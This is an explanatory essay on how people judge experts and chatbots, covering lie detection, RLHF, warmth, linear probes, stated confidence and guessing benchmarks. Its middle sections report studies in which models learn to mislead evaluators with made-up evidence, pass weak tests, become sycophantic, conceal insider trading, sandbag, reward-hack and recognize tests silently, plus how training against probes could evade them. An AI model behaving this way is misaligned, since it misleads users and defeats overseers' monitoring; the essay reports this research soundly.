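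Psychologists have tested many times whether people can detect lies from a speaker's demeanor. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined 206 experiments, with almost 25,000 judgements of more than 4,000 speakers. People judged correctly whether a speaker was lying 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right about 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Police officers, psychiatrists and other supposed experts did no better than anyone else.

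Observers believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, so seeming truthful has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. If a statement is as likely to be true as false, an observer's impression that the speaker is truthful raises the probability that it is true from 50% to about 53.5%.

Bond and DePaulo found no sign that a few people are much better at detecting lies than the 54% average. In the studies that allowed the comparison, the gap between the best and worst observers averaged 44.38 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap of 44.18 points among people of identical ability.

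Observers are consistent about whom they believe. Leggatt describes experiments by the psychologist Tim Levine, who found that people think a speaker honest if the speaker is composed, friendly and engaged and gives plausible explanations. Speakers who had one of these qualities usually had the others, but the overall impression did not correlate significantly with whether they were telling the truth. When speakers seemed as honest as they were, observers were typically right 70% to 80% of the time, compared with only 30% to 40% when they didn't. Liars with an honest manner fooled experienced US government agents 85% of the time. The qualities on Levine's list closely resemble those a designer might want in a chatbot.

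Leggatt had already warned as a Court of Appeal judge in *SS (Sri Lanka)* (2018), an immigration case, that demeanor is an unsafe basis for judging whether a witness is telling the truth. Not all English courts have followed him. In July 2022, two Family Court judges each had to consider whether a father had deliberately injured his baby. One cited Leggatt's warning, but a few days later the other gave substantial weight to her impression that the father was honest.

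### Watching a witness and reading the transcript

Wellborn reviewed experiments that tested whether people who watch a witness catch more lies than people who only read what the witness said. In one from 1968, Norman Maier and James Thurber presented interviews in which students played suspects accused of altering an exam before handing it back for regrading. People who watched the interviews were right 58% of the time, compared with about 77% for those who heard a recording or read a transcript. Because the students were acting, they may not have behaved as real liars do.

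John Hocking and colleagues avoided this problem in 1979. They told criminal justice students that lying well is important in police work and that their school would receive the results. They then showed the students' interviews to 719 people in various forms. On factual questions, people with a transcript were right 62.5% of the time. Those who saw the speaker's whole body in colour, with sound, were right 63.7% of the time, not significantly better. Those who watched silent video were right 46.7% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

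The results vary somewhat. In 1979, Glenn Littlepage and Martin Pineault found that people who heard a speaker and saw only the body were right 75.8% of the time, against 52.6% for those who saw only the face. But they did not test a transcript, and in Hocking's factual interviews seeing the body did not help in this way. Most of the useful information seems to be in the words, so someone reading a chatbot's reply loses little by not seeing a face.

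A greater difficulty is that these experiments are about lies, whereas people who consult an expert usually have more reason to worry about mistakes. A doctor who makes a wrong diagnosis generally believes it and has nothing to hide, so the theory gives no reason to expect the doctor's manner to reveal the mistake.

Wellborn also covers experiments on honest mistakes. In 1979 Gary Wells, Rod Lindsay and Tamara Ferguson staged a theft 127 times, always in front of a single witness, who then tried to pick out the thief from photographs. Mock jurors watched the cross-examination of 24 witnesses who had chosen correctly and 18 who had not. They were as likely to believe the mistaken witnesses as the accurate ones, and relied mainly on how confident the witness seemed. Most of a language model's wrong answers are probably more like honest mistakes than lies.

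### When good demeanor is for sale

A further weakness of demeanor is that expert witnesses can charge for it, because lawyers choose the experts they call and a persuasive manner wins cases. For this reason, the legal scholar Scott Brewer concluded in 1998 that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a market for it.

Selection alone can produce this effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of sound experts and 30% of unsound ones have an impressive manner. Among all experts, the manner is then twice as common in the sound ones, so it is some evidence of soundness. If lawyers hire only impressive experts, every expert the jury sees has the manner, so the ratio falls to 1 and the manner is no longer evidence. Lawyers also coach witnesses, but the effect doesn't require coaching or lying.

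Chatbots reach the public through a similar market. Developers compete for users, and one popular leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Developers can also change a model's manner directly, which is much easier than changing a person's. An unpleasant chatbot would soon lose its users, so nearly all the chatbots people use are pleasant, including the less accurate ones.

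### Why fluency is evidence about people

Fluency in the language of a field is better evidence than a steady gaze because it takes a long time to acquire. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with *contributory expertise* can do the work of a field, such as running an experiment. People with *interactional expertise* can discuss that work as insiders do, even if they can't do it themselves. They normally learn this by spending a long time with contributory experts.

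Collins, for example, had spent about three decades studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. In 2006, he and one of the physicists answered the same seven questions about gravitational waves, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins.

So an outsider can learn to talk like a physicist, but Collins needed decades to do it and learned a great deal about gravitational waves on the way. Few people would make that effort merely to sound knowledgeable, which helps explain the connection between style and knowledge that Magnus sees in people.

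Training a language model on expert text removes the connection between sounding like an expert and knowing the facts, because the model can learn style from that text more easily than facts. Every paper in a field shows how its specialists hedge, cite evidence and use technical terms, but a particular fact may appear in only a few papers, or in none. A model can therefore learn the style well while its knowledge of the facts remains patchy.

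Human experts often sound different when they reach the limits of their knowledge. They may become vague or use a term slightly wrongly, and an attentive listener can notice. But a model can describe a nonexistent syndrome in the same fluent clinical prose it uses for asthma.

### Training for approval

Later training can also make a model's answers more persuasive. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

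This works well when people can recognize a good answer. If they can't always tell, their approval rate depends on the share of answers that are right (*c*), how often they approve right answers (*a*), and how often they approve wrong ones (*b*).

approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

In an invented example, a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones, for a total approval of 66%. If the wrong answers become more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of them, total approval rises to 76% with no gain in accuracy. To reach 76% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right about 89% of the time. Training for approval may therefore favour persuasion, because raising the score that way can be much easier than improving accuracy.

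Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. In one task, a model answered questions about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote short programs. They measured how often people approved the model's work, and how often the work was correct, before and after the training. For the reading questions they tried two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and one from general preferences on Chatbot Arena.

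The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. They had three minutes for each reading question or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
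| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the reward model built from similar arguments, people misjudged more than half of the reading answers, which is worse than guessing.

The model's output had changed in substance as well as polish. Some of its arguments for wrong answers quoted the passage selectively or made up evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and some of the faulty ones still passed every test the evaluators wrote. The training favoured whatever earned approval, though nobody had set out to train a deceptive model.

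The experiment is from an earlier period and used models that were small even in 2024. Its time limits also made mistakes likely, since nobody can read such a passage in three minutes. Developers now also train models on problems where a computer can check the answer, which rewards accuracy directly, but only if the check is thorough. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues imitated human evaluators with an automatic reward that required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, and the model learned to pass simple tests. No computer can fully check advice about a rash or a difficult landlord, so approval probably still has more influence on such answers.

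### Models trained to sound warm

Warmth is more directly connected with accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies. The models ranged in size from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o.

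The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's summary reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but 7.4 is the better figure for questions with nothing personal in them.

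Personal remarks made the difference larger. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points higher when the user stated a mistaken belief, such as that the capital of France was probably London. In one example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

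Further training of any kind might have made the models less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on the same replies in a cold, direct style. The cold versions did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Instructing an ordinary model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar effect to training it to be warm, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

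It is not clear why warmth reduces accuracy. Models may learn the connection from people, who often soften the truth or avoid contradicting a friend to protect the friendship. Warm wording would then tend to appear alongside agreement in text written by people, so training a model to sound warm would also make it somewhat more likely to agree. If so, a human habit does carry over to AI systems, but it is a reason to be cautious about warmth.

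A warm tone is still weak evidence against any particular answer. A model's right and wrong answers may be equally warm, and models differ in many ways besides warmth, so a friendly new model may well be more accurate than a brusque old one. The experiment is more useful as a warning about changing a model's personality, because benchmarks may not reveal the damage. Four of the five warm models scored about the same as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school maths, and the smallest did worse only on general knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality after it made the model more sycophantic.

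### Conversational chatbots and false claims

People also seem less critical of a chatbot that talks like a person. In an experiment in *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, received a false answer and rated its credibility. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and whether participants could verify the answer.

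People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a stereotype of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgement, which normally makes people wary. A conversational style seems to stop the stereotype from coming to mind.

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that clicking a button to verify the answer reduced trust, while a small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to check did so. They may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button may not account for all of their lower trust.

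Every answer in the experiment was false, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The style might raise trust in accurate answers just as much, which would be welcome if the chatbot were usually right.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them answers from either a warm or a neutral chatbot, three right and three wrong. One question asked which individual man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants could look up anything while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

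When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some checked every answer and others none, and the people who most needed to check were the least likely to do it. Checking with another AI system predicted higher accuracy and an ordinary web search did not, but the people who used each method may have differed in other ways.

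### Reading a model's internal activity

Judges look at a witness's face because they can't see what the witness is thinking, but researchers can look inside a model. As the model processes each word or piece of a word, every layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*, which influence what the model writes next. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that researchers use to estimate one fact from those numbers, such as whether the model is being deceptive.

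To build one, researchers collect examples whose correct labels they know, such as honest and deceptive replies. They run the model on each example and record the activations at a chosen layer. A computer then finds a weight for each number so that a weighted sum is high for the deceptive replies and low for the honest ones:

score = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here the *a*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are their weights and *b* is a constant. The researchers choose a score above which the probe raises an alarm, usually by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate. Finally, they try the probe on new situations, because it may have learned some accidental feature of the examples.

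In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, built probes of this kind for Llama 3.3 70B. They trained one on replies that followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested it on more realistic cases, including ones in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

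That is a likelihood ratio of at least 95, compared with about 1.15 for a witness who seems truthful. But if only one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, about eleven out of twelve alarms would still be false. The 1% false-alarm rate also comes from conversations that had nothing to do with deception, and the probe might make more mistakes on a conversation about a con artist. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider the probes good enough to serve as a robust defence.

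A probe for deception may also miss the problem most users have. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. The same method did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through approval training. One explanation is that those models had no separate internal state for misleading people. A model that is simply wrong, like the mistaken eyewitness, may have no deception to detect.

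Probes can detect invented facts instead. In 2025, Oscar Obeso, Andy Arditi and colleagues used web searches to label the names, dates and citations in models' long answers as real or made up, then trained probes on the labels. With Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.90, meaning it would rate a made-up item as more suspicious than a real one about 90% of the time. Asking the model repeatedly and comparing the answers scored 0.71. A probe of this kind is much closer to what a reader needs, and software could use it to highlight doubtful items while the model is still writing.

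Other tools translate activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction requires a description that contains more information. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had recognized a test without mentioning it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description, like a fluent answer, can read well and still be wrong. The researchers therefore checked their main examples by other methods.

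AI companies are starting to rely on such tools. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers had shifted from trying to explain models completely to work with nearer-term safety uses. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that text may reveal less than it used to. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by translating internal activity into words, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

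People who use a chatbot normally can't see its activations, so they would have to rely on the developer to run the probe and report the results. If the developer rewarded a model for answers that a deception probe rated as honest, the model might become more honest, or its activations might change so that the probe no longer detected deception. The probe's score would look equally good either way. Developers can guard against this by keeping some probes out of training.

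## Stated confidence: when "I am sure" carries information

Few users will ever see a probe's score, but anyone can ask an adviser "How sure are you?" People can often answer usefully, because someone who knows a subject usually has some sense of how well they know it. A doctor who has treated shingles a hundred times can tell whether they recognize a rash or are guessing.

Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, describe stated confidence as a commitment, because a speaker who claims to be certain invites others to rely on the claim and loses more reputation than a hesitant speaker if it is false. Someone with weak evidence therefore has a reason to hedge, so it is sensible for listeners to give more weight to confident speakers.

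The risk exists only if listeners penalize confident mistakes. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that they do. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes Tenney and colleagues' two experiments. In the first, 48 students read a court transcript in which a key witness was either certain or unsure. They believed the certain witness more, unless the transcript also showed that the witness had got the time of a theft wrong. In that case they believed the certain witness less than the unsure one.

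In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They favoured the confident witness at first, but switched to the unsure one after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they see how well a particular person's confidence matches the facts.

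Listeners also consider whether the confidence was justified. In Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiments, a confident speaker who turned out to be wrong regained trust if the evidence had been strong, and one who was right by luck lost some trust. All of this depends on the listener discovering the mistake, which a chatbot's user often can't do.

### The first thing an eyewitness says

Many US courts distrust confident eyewitnesses. New Jersey courts instruct jurors that confidence is generally an unreliable sign of accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that this is true of confidence at trial but not of the confidence a witness expresses when first picking someone out of a properly run lineup.

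They set five conditions. The lineup contains only one suspect, alongside people known to be innocent, and the suspect doesn't stand out. The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup. The officer running the lineup doesn't know which person is the suspect, and records the witness's confidence immediately.

Wixted and Wells combined 15 sets of results from experiments designed to meet these conditions. Witnesses who picked the suspect with 90% to 100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 63.7% for those with 0% to 20% confidence. Guessing would typically give 50%, because the culprit was in about half of the lineups. A high-confidence identification was about 33 times as likely if the suspect was guilty as if the suspect was innocent, while a low-confidence one was only about 1.8 times as likely. Police may put the culprit in fewer than half of their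 lineups. If they did so in a quarter of them, a high-confidence identification would be right about 92% of the time.

Confidence quickly becomes less reliable when the conditions aren't met. In one experiment, the innocent suspect's picture was a slightly altered photo of the culprit, and highly confident witnesses were right only about 70% of the time. Praise from an officer, such as "Good, you identified the suspect", also makes confidence less reliable, because it makes mistaken witnesses much more confident and affects accurate ones less.

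Jennifer Thompson hesitated over a set of photographs for nearly five minutes before identifying Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her, saying "I think this is the guy." After encouragement from the police she became certain, and she identified him confidently at his trial in 1985. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson recalled being completely confident from the start, so the encouragement had apparently changed her memory of her doubt.

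This may help explain why the mock jurors in the staged-theft experiments could not tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Those jurors saw the witnesses only under cross-examination, and Wixted and Wells cite evidence that merely preparing for it makes witnesses more confident.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge stated confidence in two ways. *Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. To measure it, they group answers with similar confidence and add up the mismatches, giving larger groups more weight:

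calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

*Discrimination* is the ability of confidence ratings to rank right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUC, which comes from comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

AUC = pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence ÷ all pairs

A tie counts as half a pair. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

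Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten questions and get seven right. Anna says she is 70% sure every time. Her calibration error is 0, but her AUC is 0.5, because her confidence gives no hint of which three answers are wrong. Ben says he is 95% sure of six answers, which are all right, and 80% sure of the other four, of which only one is right. His calibration error is 0.25:

0.6 × |0.95 − 1| + 0.4 × |0.80 − 0.25| = 0.25

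But Ben's AUC is 0.93, so his confidence is a much better guide than Anna's to which answers to check. A listener who knows his record can also correct for his overconfidence by treating his "80% sure" as 25%, but no such correction can help with Anna. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for a listener who can learn an adviser's habits.

### What older models knew and what readers could tell

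The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers are a kind of confidence that readers don't normally see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with what 301 people inferred from the models' writing. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all now old.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

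| Model | Questions | Answers right | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence would rank the right one higher about three times in four, while readers would do so about three times in five. That internal confidence contained information about the models' mistakes that did not reach readers.

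Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of internal confidence, which probably made the set harder than usual. But that wouldn't explain why readers were so poor at ranking the answers.

In the second experiment, 179 other people saw answers in which the model said it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants trusted the "sure" answers most. They also trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra length didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with a long explanation and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, and this difference was not reliable.

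Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording followed its internal confidence. They kept only those ratings from the second experiment where wording and confidence happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low internal probability. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models. Because this simulation reused existing ratings, it doesn't show how people would respond over time to a model that always spoke this way.

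Better wording did not make the participants' own answers more accurate. They could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to correct them. When they overruled the models on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the models on the same questions. An honest "not sure" would be most useful outside an experiment, where someone who doubts an answer can check another source.

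Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' explanations sounded more confident than the models were. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may make models too convincing. After writing an answer, a model may also continue with whatever text best supports it. If the first reason is correct, such training resembles the officer's "Good, you identified the suspect", because both reward an answer for sounding right even if it is wrong.

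### "Probably" in newer models

Newer models can hedge when told to, but their hedges don't have stable meanings. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict that sentence. They averaged this figure for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely".

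On similar questions, a phrase such as "probably" was a fair guide to a model's internal confidence. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.26 when the researchers applied the phrase's meaning from one set of questions to a different set. A reader who has learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in history can't assume that it means the same in medicine.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which left little room for error.

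Most models ranked phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between sentences with a hedge and sentences without one. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when the researchers left out the sentences without a hedge. Readers can therefore learn more from whether a model hedges than from which phrase it chooses.

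Liu and Cohan compared a model's words with its consistency rather than its accuracy. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"Very likely" Means "Uncertain"?*, compared phrases with whether answers were right, using two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. They gave 115 phrases the numerical values that people assign to them, such as 0.5 for "toss-up". With these values, the models' phrases separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and task, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school maths problems.

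Duan and colleagues also used software to learn, from each model's past answers, how often the model was right when it used each phrase, much as a listener might learn how often Ben is right when he says he is "80% sure". The phrases then worked about as well as methods that require asking a model the same question many times. Both groups of researchers prompted the models to express uncertainty, so their results don't show how often models hedge unprompted.

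### How often models guess

The clearest way to express doubt is to decline to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures whether models do this with a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*. It consists of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer. The models can't search the web, and their instructions say that it is better not to answer than to answer wrongly. The firm reports how often a model gives a wrong answer to the questions it fails to get right:

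guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate". In autumn 2026, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, works out to about 69%. Artificial Analysis reports that it got 68% of the questions right and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it got about 22% wrong out of the 32% it didn't get right.

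These rates translate almost directly into likelihood ratios for one cue, that the model answered instead of declining. A model has always answered when it is right, and when it isn't right, it has answered at roughly its guessing rate. Dividing 1 by that rate gives a ratio of about 25 for Gemini 4 Argon, 9 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 1.45 for Claude Fable 5.1. On questions like these, the fact that Argon answers is strong evidence that it is right, while the fact that Fable answers adds little to what its overall record already shows.

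A low guessing rate does not by itself make a model's answers reliable, because reliability also depends on how much the model knows. The table shows this for two models from the 2025 version of the test and two from the 2026 version. Some figures are calculated from the published accuracy, guessing rate or net score, and the last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Share of its answers that were wrong |
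|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (2026) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |

When it didn't have the right answer, GPT-5 guessed about three times as often as Claude 4.5 Haiku. But Haiku had the right answer much less often, so the answers each model gave were about equally likely to be wrong. Among the 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but the answers it gave were over three times as likely to be wrong.

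A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0%. In September 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that few people would choose as an expert. The rate also doesn't account for hedging within an answer, so a model that replies "I'm not certain, but perhaps 1887" gets no credit for the warning if the year is wrong. The same model may also behave differently in an ordinary chat, because models in the test can't search the web and are instructed to decline when unsure.

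The rate can change sharply between versions. It fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess partly because most benchmarks reward it. In Jackson and colleagues' summary of the argument, these tests give no credit for declining to answer, which encourages overconfidence in the later stages of training.

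On a typical benchmark, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from guessing is *p*, so guessing beats declining to answer whenever *p* is above zero. If a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing earns it about 10 points and produces about 90 false statements. A model that honestly answers "I don't know" to all 100 scores 0 and ranks lower.

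The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score from guessing is:

*p* − *k* × (1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With a penalty of 1 point, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. Testers can choose a penalty to suit the harm a mistake would do, and state it in the question. A model that can judge its own uncertainty should decline more often as the penalty rises. During training, such a penalty could discourage a model from answering when it is unsure, much as the fear of losing credibility discourages a witness.

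Artificial Analysis deducts 1 point from its net score for each wrong answer. Under this rule, even a perfectly calibrated model would do best to answer when 60% sure, and would get 40% of those questions wrong. Some guessing is therefore consistent with good judgement under the rule, though it may not suit a patient asking about a drug dose.

The firm also penalizes guessing in its overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall score and avoiding guesses another 5%. A model that gets 60% of the questions right and declines the rest would earn 11 of these 15 points. If it guessed at the rest and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would rise to 70%, but its guessing rate would be 100%, so it would earn only 7 points.

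Penalties for wrong answers can give models too much credit for declining to answer. Under the 2025 net score, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues report that no real model came close to this, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. Testers can avoid overrating such models by publishing accuracy next to the net score.

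Scoring rules probably don't explain all of this. Google and Anthropic compete on much the same benchmarks, yet Gemini 4 Argon has a guessing rate of 4% and Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69%. Developers evidently have considerable freedom to train models to answer "I don't know".

### When to rely on a model's confidence

Stated confidence is a useful sign of trustworthiness for a particular version of a model if tests on similar questions show that the model sounds surer, or is more likely to answer, when its answer would be right. Gemini 4 Argon's willingness to answer short factual questions meets this standard. Extending that result to questions about legal strategy or a rash would require new tests, because Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of a model's confidence phrases shifts between tasks.

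It can help to tell the model, as Artificial Analysis does, that no answer is better than a wrong one. It also makes sense to ask how sure the model is before praising or disputing its answer, since any reaction becomes part of the text the model works from. Steyvers and colleagues note that the confidence a model states in words or percentages has been less accurate than its internal probabilities. Developers could match the model's wording to those probabilities.

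When nobody has tested a model, its expressions of doubt deserve more weight than its expressions of confidence. Wixted and Wells found that an eyewitness's low initial confidence was a warning sign even when the police had run the lineup badly, while high confidence was reliable only when they had run it well. Much the same is probably true of a model rewarded in training for sounding sure. Its "I'm certain" may mean little, but an unprompted "I'm not sure" is a good reason to check its answer.

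## Professional norms: duties, interests and penalties

A doctor may know the best treatment and still recommend a worse one, for example because a drug company pays the doctor for each prescription. Credentials, records and confidence mainly show whether an expert can give a good answer, but a client also needs some reason to think the expert will try to. Professionals usually have three reasons to try: they have learned to take the duties of the job seriously, they gain nothing by misleading the client, and they could lose a licence or an income if they did.

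Duties, interests and penalties each give a reason to trust an expert, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. A surgeon who earns a fee per operation has a financial interest in operating, but conscience or fear of a lawsuit may outweigh it. A chatbot's duties come from its training, while the interests and penalties belong mostly to the company that built it.

### Trust and reliance

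In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Trust, for Baier, depends on another person's goodwill and exposes the truster to harm if that goodwill is missing. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because he did not walk for their benefit. Similarly, shoppers who have stopped trusting one another can still rely on fear of the security guards to keep people from poisoning the food. In Baier's terms, a doctor's sense of duty is a reason to trust the doctor, while the threat of losing a licence is only a reason to rely on the doctor.

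*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. If trust depends on goodwill, the trusted party must be able to have feelings towards the truster, and if it depends on duty, we must be able to hold the trusted party responsible. Ryan thinks AI systems meet neither condition, and that calling them trustworthy draws attention away from the people who build and use them.

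In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen (2022) argues that trust does not require anyone's goodwill. A climber who trusts a rope has stopped asking whether it will hold. People trust their phones and search engines in the same way, and Nguyen thinks they can feel betrayed when these fail.

The film experiments, in which people adopted wrong answers they had not asked for, suggest that Nguyen gives the better description of how people treat chatbots. But whether the attitude Nguyen describes is wise depends on the evidence behind it. A climber, for example, can stop thinking about the rope because a manufacturer has tested it. Ryan's point about responsibility also holds, since nobody can sue a model.

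Users can leave much of the dispute unresolved. An adviser's conscience is useful in practice because it leads them to behave well in unfamiliar situations and when bad behaviour would benefit them. Researchers can test whether a model behaves well in such cases without deciding whether it has goodwill.

### How developers train duties into a model

People's sense of duty tends to carry over from one situation to another, so their teachers don't have to prepare them for every temptation. For example, a nurse who reports her own dosing error will probably also admit when she doesn't know the answer to a question.

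AI developers now publish something like a professional code. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should act and why. Both call for honesty and warn against flattery. Such a document has no effect until the developer trains the model on it, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several ways to do that.

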